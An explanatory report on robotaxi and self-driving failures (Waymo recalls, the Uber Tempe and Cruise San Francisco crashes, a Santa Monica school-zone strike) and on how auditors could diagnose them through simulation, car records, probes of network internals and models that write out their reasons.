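Suppose a car comes up behind a lorry that is braking hard. It can brake hard too, or it can steer between two cones into the next lane. Let $p$ be the probability that the software gives to that lane being closed. Let $C_{\text{closed}}$ be the cost it assigns to entering a closed lane, and $C_{\text{hazard}}$ the cost it assigns to staying behind the lorry. If it simply compares expected costs, it will enter the lane when

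$$p \, C_{\text{closed}} < C_{\text{hazard}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{C_{\text{hazard}}}{C_{\text{closed}}}.$$

Three cars with made-up numbers show how either fault can lead to the same swerve.

| Car | Probability it gives to a closure | It enters if the probability is below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise the closure | 10% | 50% | Enters |
| Gives too much weight to the lorry | 90% | 95% | Enters |
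| Handles both correctly | 90% | 50% | Stays out |

The first car fails part one of the working definition because it doesn't represent what matters for the drive. The second may have an excellent model of the road but a badly adjusted planner.

"Failing to recognise" also covers several faults. The sensors may have missed the cones. The software may have located every cone without identifying them as a line, or it may have relied too heavily on a stored map that showed the lane as open. Waymo's description of the Phoenix case would fit both a camera that missed the closure sign and software that read the sign but didn't connect it to the ramp.

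The June update changed recognition and priorities together. That was sensible if both were wrong, but it meant that when cars entered closed lanes again in October, an outsider couldn't tell whether the new recognition or the new priorities had failed, or whether a later release had undone some of the work.

In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo says of the November recall that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane "and continue driving" in it. A car that swerved into the lane to avoid a hazard no longer has that reason to stay there once it has passed the hazard. If it carries on at speed, it probably either hasn't recognised that it is in a closed lane or can't find a safe way back. The car's records of its detections and planned paths would show which.

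The incident counts can't show whether the June update helped. The June report lists 13 cars over 38 days in the spring, and the autumn list has 11 incidents over 40 days. The rates look similar, but Waymo had extended its freeway service to Miami and Austin in the meantime, so its cars may have been driving many more freeway miles. Both periods also begin and end with an incident, which exaggerates the rate, and the June report mentions unspecified "other events". To judge the update, an analyst would need to know how many closures the cars met before and after it.

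### The rolling roadblock

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on slow or stop everything behind them, for example so a crew can clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Nothing on the road surface marks this kind of closure. Drivers have to understand that the police cars are driving slowly on purpose and that the empty road ahead of them is off limits. Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech* attributes the Waymo's behaviour to treating the police as an obstacle. This may well be right, but a video of the attempt can't establish it. The software could also have identified the police cars correctly and still rated stopping on a freeway as riskier than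 passing them, much as in the June report.

In a simulator, the tester could run the scene once with police cars and once with two slow lorries side by side at the same speed. If the car tries to pass in the same way both times, the presence of police isn't affecting its driving. If it holds back only behind the police cars, the software has at least some of the right idea, and the tester can then vary the lights, the spacing and the width of the shoulder.

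According to the recall report, the June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. A traffic break on an ordinary stretch of freeway could easily fall outside that condition. Police can set up a rolling roadblock at short notice, so advance warning would be hard to arrange. Auto.cz reports that the police had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

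### An officer out of sight

The second November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It follows a collision on 8 May 2026. The Straits Times reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the filing, gives more detail:

1. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped.
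2. Cross-traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
3. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Of these cases, this one looks most like a failure of the world model, because the second part of the definition requires the model to keep track of things that pass out of sight. When an officer disappears behind a bus, the model should still represent the officer as present and the instruction as in force.

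If a driver briefly loses sight of an officer who has stopped traffic, the order to stop probably still stands. As a rough calculation, suppose officers hold a line of traffic for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. The chance that the order still stands after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/30}$, which is about 90% after three seconds and 72% after ten. Even after ten seconds, the driver should wait for a new signal, because the officer can't usefully wave on a driver who can't see them.

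An officer usually signals one stream of traffic to stop because another is about to move. A driver who understands this will expect a vehicle to appear from behind the obstruction, even though the junction looks empty.

AutoSpies suggests that the car "forgot" the order, but the published sequence fits other explanations. The software may have kept the officer in its memory but applied a faulty rule that an instruction lapses when nobody is visibly giving it. Or it may have kept both the officer and the order in memory but wrongly inferred from the clear junction that the order was over. Neither error needs the same repair as a lost memory. A modular car's records might show whether the officer stayed on its list of objects while hidden.

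The distinction test from the taxi experiment suits this case because everyone agrees which difference in the car's history should matter. A tester would run two scenes that end with the same view, a clear junction and no visible officer. In one, an officer had signalled the car to stop a few seconds earlier. If the car sets off after the same delay in both, the order had no lasting effect on it. The tester could also vary how long the officer stays hidden to find out how long any effect lasts.

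Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, the day of the traffic break. The update dealt with hand signals at junctions, so the two events don't show that the update failed. But a driver who understands that police can override the ordinary rules of the road can apply this to both an officer's hand signals and a line of patrol cars. Waymo's repairs so far seem to have dealt with these situations one at a time.

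### Floodwater and a power cut

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Nobody was hurt.

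This filing is unusually helpful because it shows that the car did detect the water. The car also seems to have registered some uncertainty, since it slowed down, so it did reasonably well on the fourth part of the definition. The software may have failed to predict that the water would carry the car away, which would be a fault in the third part. Or it may have predicted the danger correctly but rated stopping on a fast road as worse. The second explanation is plausible because Waymo says the defect occurs on higher-speed roads, where a stationary car is in more danger of being hit from behind. The water's depth is also hard to estimate, because the surface hides the road and a camera can't easily tell ten centimetres from a metre.

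Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident in April, it changed its map and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of these may have been slower streets, which the April limits didn't cover.

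CBS News also mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. When traffic lights go dark, drivers in California are supposed to stop and then take turns, as they would at an all-way stop. A car that halts because it is unsure meets the fourth part of the definition, but a reasonable model would also predict that halting blocks the traffic behind it. A bystander can't tell whether a stopped car has a faulty model of dark traffic lights, or has a sound one and is waiting for an answer from remote staff or has lost its phone connection.

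### How often people make these mistakes

AutoSpies writes that a rookie driver is better than Waymo's cars at staying out of closed lanes and obeying police officers. That may be true, but people also drive into work zones and floods, and sometimes die there, so a fair comparison needs rates for both. When Waymo's Safety Board considered the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, according to NHTSA. The filings on the spring freeway closures and the flood include no rate for human drivers.

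Waymo's own rate on freeways is also unclear, because its published comparison leaves out freeway miles. If a tenth of the fleet's 4 million miles a week were on freeways, the cars drove about 2.3 million freeway miles in the 40 days to 9 November and had one closed-lane incident every 210,000 miles. Someone who drives 4,000 freeway miles a year would take 52 years to cover that distance, so at this rate they would enter a closed lane about once in a driving lifetime. That doesn't seem far worse than human drivers. But the one-tenth is a guess. If the true share was a fiftieth, the figure would be about once a decade, which most people would consider a poor record.

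The clustering of the incidents may be more revealing than the average. Of the 13 cars in the June report, 12 went wrong on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Human errors of attention are mostly independent, so if one driver in a thousand misreads a closure, seven drivers from one small fleet should almost never do so on the same day. The clusters suggest that some feature of those closures made the software fail nearly every time, or at least far more often than usual.

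A badly marked closure could produce the same pattern by confusing everybody. Slade recalled that one lane was gone, another was "who knows where", and cars were "all over the place going in". The best comparison group is therefore the other traffic at the same closure. If a highway camera had filmed the site, an investigator could count how many human drivers and how many Waymos passed it that night, and how many of each went between the cones.

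The consequences differ too. A motorist who enters a work zone by mistake will usually see the machinery, slow down and look for a way out, whereas the June report describes cars that "drive at speed" through one. Workers on the road have good reason to care more about speed than about the number of entries, and a comparison with human drivers that counted only entries would leave speed out.

### Limits on where the cars drive

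Waymo first responded to each of these freeway and flood cases by narrowing the operating domain. It restricted freeway driving in April, May and November, and it kept cars away from roads at risk of flooding. This is good practice because the company can do it within hours, whereas the June software took four weeks to begin reaching the cars and the hand-signal update took four months.

But restricting where the cars go does not change the driving software. Suppose a car mishandles half of the flooded high-speed roads it encounters, and new weather controls prevent 95% of those encounters. Incidents will fall by 95%, but the car will still mishandle half of the floods it does encounter. A regulator who sees only the drop in incidents could easily conclude that the software has improved.

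The limit also depends on someone knowing about the hazard beforehand. This works fairly well for planned roadworks, less well for a flash flood, and hardly at all for a traffic break. California's DMV said that the November incidents happened despite a restriction already in place, so even on freeways the limits did not prevent every incident.

NHTSA doesn't treat such a limit as a finished repair. In its reply to the flood recall, it marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing one. The June freeway recall is less clear-cut, because Waymo combined new software with better advance information about planned work zones. If the cars had then gone a year without an incident, nobody outside the company could have told whether the software or the information was responsible.

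A restriction shows outsiders that the company doesn't trust its software in those conditions. What it shows about the world model depends on whether the car or the company applies the limit. If the car detects standing water or an unexpected row of cones, determines that it is outside its operating domain and pulls over, that is direct evidence that it registers its own uncertainty. Waymo's April flood limits came from weather controls and edited maps, which would work equally well for a car that couldn't detect water. They also reduce the evidence available, since a car that never meets a flood provides no new information about how it would handle one.

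### What California has asked for

The ban will last until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions". CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and will then review the corrections. The Los Angeles Times describes the standard as "sufficient evidence" that the cars can operate safely on freeways. The DMV has not published a list of tests, the number of closures the cars must handle or the failure rate it would accept.

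A flexible condition has some advantages. Waymo might prepare specifically for a fixed test, and the DMV may not yet know what went wrong. The DMV can also ask for more if the first evidence is weak. But "effective" could refer to results alone, and Waymo could get good results on planned closures from a better feed of roadworks data, without any change in what the cars understand about cones. This would protect most road crews, but not a crew that closes a lane at short notice after a crash. The DMV would therefore have to ask which part of the improvement comes from the software and test that part with the advance information switched off.

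A natural first test is to replay the known incidents in simulation with the new software. There are 24 if each car in the June report counts as one. They are useful because the old software is known to fail on them, but Waymo's engineers will also have worked hardest on these cases. Even if they were a random sample of difficult closures, success on all 24 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 12% on similar closures.

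Variations on those scenes would be a stronger test. A tester could vary five details in each of the 24 scenes: the spacing of the cones, the arrow board, visible workers, a police car, and a braking vehicle ahead. With two settings for each detail, there would be 32 versions of each scene, or 768 in total. The braking vehicle is especially useful because it separates the two causes in the June report. A car that enters the closed lane only when something brakes in front of it probably has the wrong priorities, while a car that enters either way probably hasn't recognised the closure. As with any audit by simulator, someone other than Waymo should choose the settings and keep them secret until the test.

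Simulation can't fully replace testing at real lane closures, and the ban rules out driverless testing on California's freeways. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. These tests can include real closures, but a good specialist will take over before the car reaches the cones, and the log will then show a safe drive. To use such drives as evidence, the DMV would need a record of every takeover near a closure and a simulation of what the car would have done without the takeover.

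## Reading the car's own records after a crash

Outsiders have plenty of video of Waymo's cars passing school buses and entering closed lanes, but they can't tell which of several faults was responsible. Investigators of two earlier crashes could be much more specific because they had the cars' internal records.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The operator, who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone.

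Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the car's data and a playback of what its sensors had recorded. Investigators used both to build the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the table simplifies.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
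| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
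| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car's sensors detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Why the software kept losing her track

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label.

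It takes at least two positions to estimate a velocity:

$$v \approx \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}.$$

Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, the software changed its label for Herzberg several times. Each change in effect deleted her earlier position, $x_1$. The software was left with one position and no velocity, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about a metre and a half in those 1.1 seconds, which is enough to show which way they are going.

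When a label lasted long enough for a new track to build up, the assigned goal caused a different error. The software assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling with the traffic, so it predicted that she would move along the left lane, when she was walking across it.

Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict from a pedestrian's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design didn't account for jaywalkers.

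At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan was no longer possible. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to step in, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, even the hardest braking Uber allowed couldn't have prevented the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

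The delay was a design decision, whereas the stationary object was a false belief, and the records let investigators separate the two.

By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in time without emergency braking if the software had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in a little over two seconds.

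### What the video would have suggested

Herzberg becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before the impact, but the car's data show that its sensors had detected her long before that. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night also found that visibility was considerably better than it looked on the recording. Someone with only the video might reasonably have concluded that the car couldn't see her in the dark.

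The car also slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert sounded. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before the impact because the car's route turned right at the next junction. The slowdown could be mistaken for a late reaction to her.

The investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's motion against Volvo's control modules, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the crash, and the two agreed. But the labels and predicted paths came only from Uber. The group responsible for the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for self-driving and a Volvo director. The data were unflattering to Uber, which is some reason to trust them.

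Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It tested a September 2018 version by replaying the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. But Uber ran the replay itself, on the scene its engineers had most reason to study. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

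An auditor could have found these faults before the crash. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and an auditor could have searched the data from ordinary drives for objects whose labels kept switching. The gap in how the software handled pedestrians was even easier to find because it was part of the design. An auditor could have asked Uber's engineers what the software predicted a person would do away from a crosswalk.

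### A woman under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) based most of his study of the crash on the resulting public documents, which are a 109-page report from Quinn Emanuel and a redacted 86-page analysis from Exponent.

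Exponent concluded that the taxi couldn't have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Its sensors detected the other car hitting the woman, and it slowed marginally a fraction of a second before it hit her too. After the impact, the software made three errors:

- It failed to detect where the woman was.
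- It was wrong about which part of the taxi had hit her.
- It was wrong about where the taxi itself was.

Because of these errors, the taxi tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Pulling over is sensible after some collisions. For example, if another car has scraped the taxi's side, staying in a busy lane may get it hit again. But with a person underneath, any movement is dangerous. An error about the taxi's own position could also matter, because a car already at the kerb has little reason to move. The rule for when to pull over may have been sound, but the software may have applied it to a collision that hadn't happened.

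This is another failure to keep track of something that passes out of sight. A driver who hits a person and then can't see them should suspect that the person is under the car. According to Fox Business, the analysis found that a human driver would have done better than the taxi.

Press summaries of these documents may be unreliable. Luu, who published notes on the lawyers' report, read five news stories about it and suspected that four were by writers who hadn't read the report.

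### What regulators first saw

Cruise met regulators the morning after the crash. It had a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and says it tried to send them the whole video. Only part went through because of "internet connectivity issues", according to the lawyers' report quoted in Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024).

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's summary, one reason was that the company hadn't disclosed at that meeting that its car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who works on automated driving, notes that Cruise did mention both the pull-over and the dragging in its "30-Day Report" to NHTSA.

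Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned afterwards and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies that opened investigations.

Even without understanding the software, the regulators could have identified the dragging from the whole video, but they depended on the company to send it. A rule requiring makers to hand over the original file promptly would remove much of this dependence.

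The later disclosure was much fuller, but it also came through the company. Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Cruise was also under some pressure to release the report. According to a notice from the company, a judge at California's utilities commission had directed Cruise to file a copy.

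### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model".

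Waymo's post doesn't name the study behind the model or give the inputs, such as the human's reaction time. Peer review of a model also doesn't cover a later calculation made with it about a particular crash.

Still, the published speeds reveal something about the calculation. The distance a car covers while it brakes from speed $v_0$ to speed $v_1$ at a constant rate $a$ is

$$d = \frac{v_0^2 - v_1^2}{2a}.$$

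Suppose both drivers brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The Waymo would have braked over the last 3.2 metres before impact and the modelled human over the last 1.2 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the two-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so the difference between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph depends on the human starting to brake that much later. If the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner or later than the model assumes, the human's impact speed would be about 12 or 16 mph, respectively.

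An outsider can't check the figure of 14 mph without the inputs, although it is entirely plausible that a computer starts to brake a quarter of a second before a person does. The Tempe report gives more detail about a simulation in which Volvo tested whether its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, would have saved Herzberg. Volvo tried 20 variations of her walk, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The report also says that Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

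### Caution before the child appeared

A fast reaction is evidence of good detection, but much weaker evidence about the world model, which should represent the chance that a child will run out from behind an SUV outside a school. Waymo's comparison appears to start the human driver at the same speed and in the same place as the car, so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph.

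The starting speed matters a great deal. If the modelled human had been driving at 12 mph when the child appeared, with the same reaction time, braking and distance, the car would have stopped before reaching her. This holds as long as the reaction time assumed in the model is above about 0.3 seconds.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case on 28 January, also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

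The speed limits near the crash don't establish whether the car had been speeding. The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) place the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. But a car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph in about 20 feet of gentle acceleration and still have just enough room to detect the child and brake as Waymo describes.

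An investigator could answer both questions from the car's records. Its speed over the previous few seconds would show whether it broke the speed limit. Its planned speed for the next few seconds would show whether it was keeping its speed down because of the parked cars or still accelerating after turning into the street.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for the car's planned paths and predictions, as it did in the school-bus investigation. It also asked about any simulations of the incident and how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy, so the public has Waymo's figures and the NTSB's preliminary account. That account draws on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. It confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

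The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released those findings in March. In November, The Straits Times mentioned the NHTSA investigation without reporting an outcome.

### If the car had been an end-to-end network

The errors in the cars' internal models in Tempe and San Francisco became known only after someone was hurt, and only because the companies cooperated. The last two columns of the Tempe table were also available only because Uber's system produced a label and a predicted path for each object. An end-to-end network with no readable outputs would not have provided them.

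Investigators could still have shown that the laser sensor detected Herzberg and that the car didn't plan to brake for her. But without a way to read the network's internal activity, they couldn't have told from these data whether it had failed to detect her, treated her as stationary or predicted that she would wait.

US rules do little to fill this gap. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a standing order, and Waymo filed its report on Santa Monica five days after the crash. The order doesn't require companies to record what the software predicted. California's vehicle code requires an autonomous car to store its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. The federal regulation on event data recorders covers measurements such as speed and braking, in cars whose makers choose to fit a recorder. A maker could satisfy both recording rules without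 storing any labels or predicted paths.

Good sensor recordings from an end-to-end car may be more useful than they look, because investigators can replay them. They could run the Tempe data through the same network, then edit the data to add a crosswalk or remove Herzberg's bicycle and run it again. If the network braked early only when there was a crosswalk, they would have strong evidence that it didn't predict people crossing elsewhere, even though it stored no statement to that effect.

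A replay only works if the maker has kept the exact version of the network that was driving, since a retrained one may behave differently. If the network has a running memory, the replay also needs the memory it held when the recording began, or a recording long enough to rebuild it. Thirty seconds of recording would probably be enough for a pedestrian crossing a road, but it might not be for a police officer who stopped the traffic a minute earlier and then disappeared behind a bus.

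## Looking inside the network: readable outputs, probes and stated reasons

An auditor who has the exact network that was driving can replay a crash, stop the network partway through its computation, read its internal activity, and change that activity to check whether the planned path changes too. Some designs make this easier because the software produces readable intermediate results or writes out a reason for each manoeuvre. Researchers have tried these methods on driving models they could download or train themselves, which are not the models in commercial robotaxis.

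### Parts that an auditor can check separately

Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, builds its software around internal predictions, such as the colour of a traffic light or what another driver will do next. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, an article for the company, gives the example of a truck that fails to move off at a green light. With readable predictions, engineers can check whether the software

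1. missed the signal altogether
2. misread its colour
3. expected an approaching car to run its own red light
4. made a bad decision from correct information.

If the truck had one undivided network, Bagnell argues, they could only find more training data, retrain and hope.

He also claims that separate checks need "exponentially smaller quantities of data". Suppose ten details of a junction matter, such as low sun or an approaching car, and each has two settings. Testing the whole driver on every combination takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ scenes. If reading the traffic light depends on only four of those details, testing that part takes $2^4 = 16$ scenes, and testing three parts of that size separately takes 48. With twenty details, testing the whole driver would take more than a million scenes, while testing six such parts separately would take 96.

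The argument is sound if each part depends on so few details. But a detail that seems irrelevant can matter, as when a moving lorry blocks the view of a traffic light. Bagnell gives no measurements of the saving, and Aurora has a commercial interest in the design he recommends.

Software can also drive badly even when its predictions are correct. Suppose it correctly reads the green light and correctly estimates a 2% chance that the approaching car will run its red light. If the planner waits whenever that risk is above 1%, the truck will sit at the green light although both predictions passed their checks. Similarly, testing only Uber's labels before the Tempe crash would have revealed some confusion between vehicles and bicycles, but not the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. Guan and colleagues argue more generally that the scores engineers use to improve detection may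 be only weakly related to good planning.

Aurora also writes some traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, directly into its software. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, says that these fixed rules make it possible to verify the system and explain it to regulators. An auditor can check that the truck stops whenever its software detects a red light. But the rule doesn't apply if the software classifies a red light as green, so the guarantee depends on accurate perception.

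Many end-to-end systems have readable outputs too. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, a research system that trains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction together with the planner. An auditor should check whether the planner relies on these readable outputs. One test is to delete the cones from the list of detected objects and run the planner again. In a strictly modular car, the planner has no other source of information about the cones, so it will plan as if they weren't there. In a jointly trained network, the planner may also receive information about the cones through unlabelled internal numbers. If the planned path stays the same, the planner may be making little use of the list.

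### How to train and score a probe

The taxi researchers used probes to read a junction from a network's internal activity. To read another car's speed from a driving network, an auditor would do the following:

1. Run the network on many scenes in which the other car's speed is known.
2. Save the network's internal activity in each scene as a list of numbers, $z$.
3. Fit a simple formula, $\hat{p} = w \cdot z + b$, that estimates the speed from those numbers. The network itself doesn't change.
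4. Score the formula on scenes that were not used to fit it.

The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the true speed in scene $i$, $\hat{p}_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar{p}$ is the average speed. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0.

*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) probed networks that generate traffic manoeuvres for simulated tests, such as a car cutting in on a motorway. The main network, trained on about 44,600 real manoeuvres from German motorways, compresses each manoeuvre into ten numbers.

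A simple probe recovered the other car's starting position across the road from those ten numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and its starting speed with 0.94. When the researchers replaced the ten numbers with random ones, the scores fell to about zero. For the length of each phase of the manoeuvre, the simple probe scored 0.11 or less, while a small neural network probe scored between 0.46 and 0.66.

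The score depends on the probe as well as the network, because a powerful probe may compute a fact that the network never did. Mammen and colleagues therefore also probed a standard statistical compression of the same manoeuvres, which has learned nothing about driving. The best single number in the network predicted the starting position with an $R^2$ of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best one in the compression, so most of that accuracy was achievable without a trained network.

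### A starting position that fades

The same team probed a small network that processes a manoeuvre in 100 steps and keeps a running memory of 32 numbers. The table gives the probes' $R^2$ for four facts about the other car at three points in the manoeuvre.

| Fact | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Starting speed | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Final position | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
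| Final speed | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Mammen and colleagues conclude that the network gradually loses information about how the manoeuvre began. This may be sensible, since continuing the manoeuvre mainly requires information about where the car is now. They also describe the network as a simple demonstration, not a world model in the strict sense, because it doesn't take actions into account. The figures can't be used to estimate how quickly a commercial car's system loses such information.

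The method would suit an audit of a car's memory, though. A tester could train a probe to detect whether a worker is behind the digger, then check its accuracy one, five and twenty seconds after the worker walks out of sight. The same test would work for a police officer's order to stop after the officer disappears behind a bus.

A falling probe score would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that the car's network had lost the information about the worker. In the motorway network, a series of layers turns the ten numbers back into a manoeuvre. Across three consecutive layers, the score for the starting position fell from 0.970 to 0.102, then rose to 0.985. Each layer receives its input only from the one before, so the middle layer must have contained the starting position in a form that the simple probe couldn't detect.

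### Readable doesn't mean used

A high score can mislead in the opposite direction. Mammen and colleagues point out that a network may contain information that its later layers do not use. A driving network might encode the state of a flashing arrow board simply because the board is in the picture, yet steer by the cones alone. A probe could read the arrow board equally well in that network and in one that steers according to it.

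An auditor can tell these networks apart by changing a network's internal activity and then running the rest of the network. Beckmann and colleagues did this by swapping junction patterns in the taxi network.

Mammen and colleagues did something similar with the motorway network. They varied each of the ten numbers in turn and measured the resulting manoeuvres. Four had a strong and consistent effect on something physical, such as speed or final position, and the other six had weak effects or none. Raising one number by 0.2 changed the car's starting and final speeds by 0.16 standard deviations each.

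A neural-network probe could read the durations fairly well, but raising any single number by 0.2 changed them by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Several numbers together may still control them. The effects were also far from proportional, so a tester couldn't assume that doubling a change would double its effect.

Evidence from robotics is encouraging. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies patterns of activity for speed and direction inside models that control robots. Changing those patterns while the robots were running altered their behaviour without retraining the models. But these models don't drive cars, and the motorway network only generates traffic for a simulator.

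This kind of experiment on a driving network could answer the question that Waymo's June recall left open. Suppose a car swerves into a closed lane to avoid a braking lorry, and a tester has found the pattern that represents a closure. The tester could strengthen that pattern and run the scene again. If the car now stays out of the lane, it probably hadn't recognised the closure clearly enough. If it still swerves, it probably gives the lorry too much weight. The tester should also try random changes of the same size, because an artificial change can put a network into a state that never arises on the road.

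### Cars that write out their reasons

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both text and a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, which anyone can download, writes a short explanation such as "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. If these explanations were reliable, a regulator could read them to learn why the car chose its path.

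The way developers make the training data is one reason to doubt a network's stated reasons. For *AutoDrive-R²* (2025), one language model wrote reasons for thousands of recorded images and paths, and another checked them, leaving 6,000 examples. These reasons are plausible accounts of why a driver might have taken each path, rather than records of how anyone chose it. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the reasons from the internal trace of a rule-based planner that chose the path. The training examples then contain the actual reasons for each path, but a network could still learn from them to write reasons and plan paths more or less separately.

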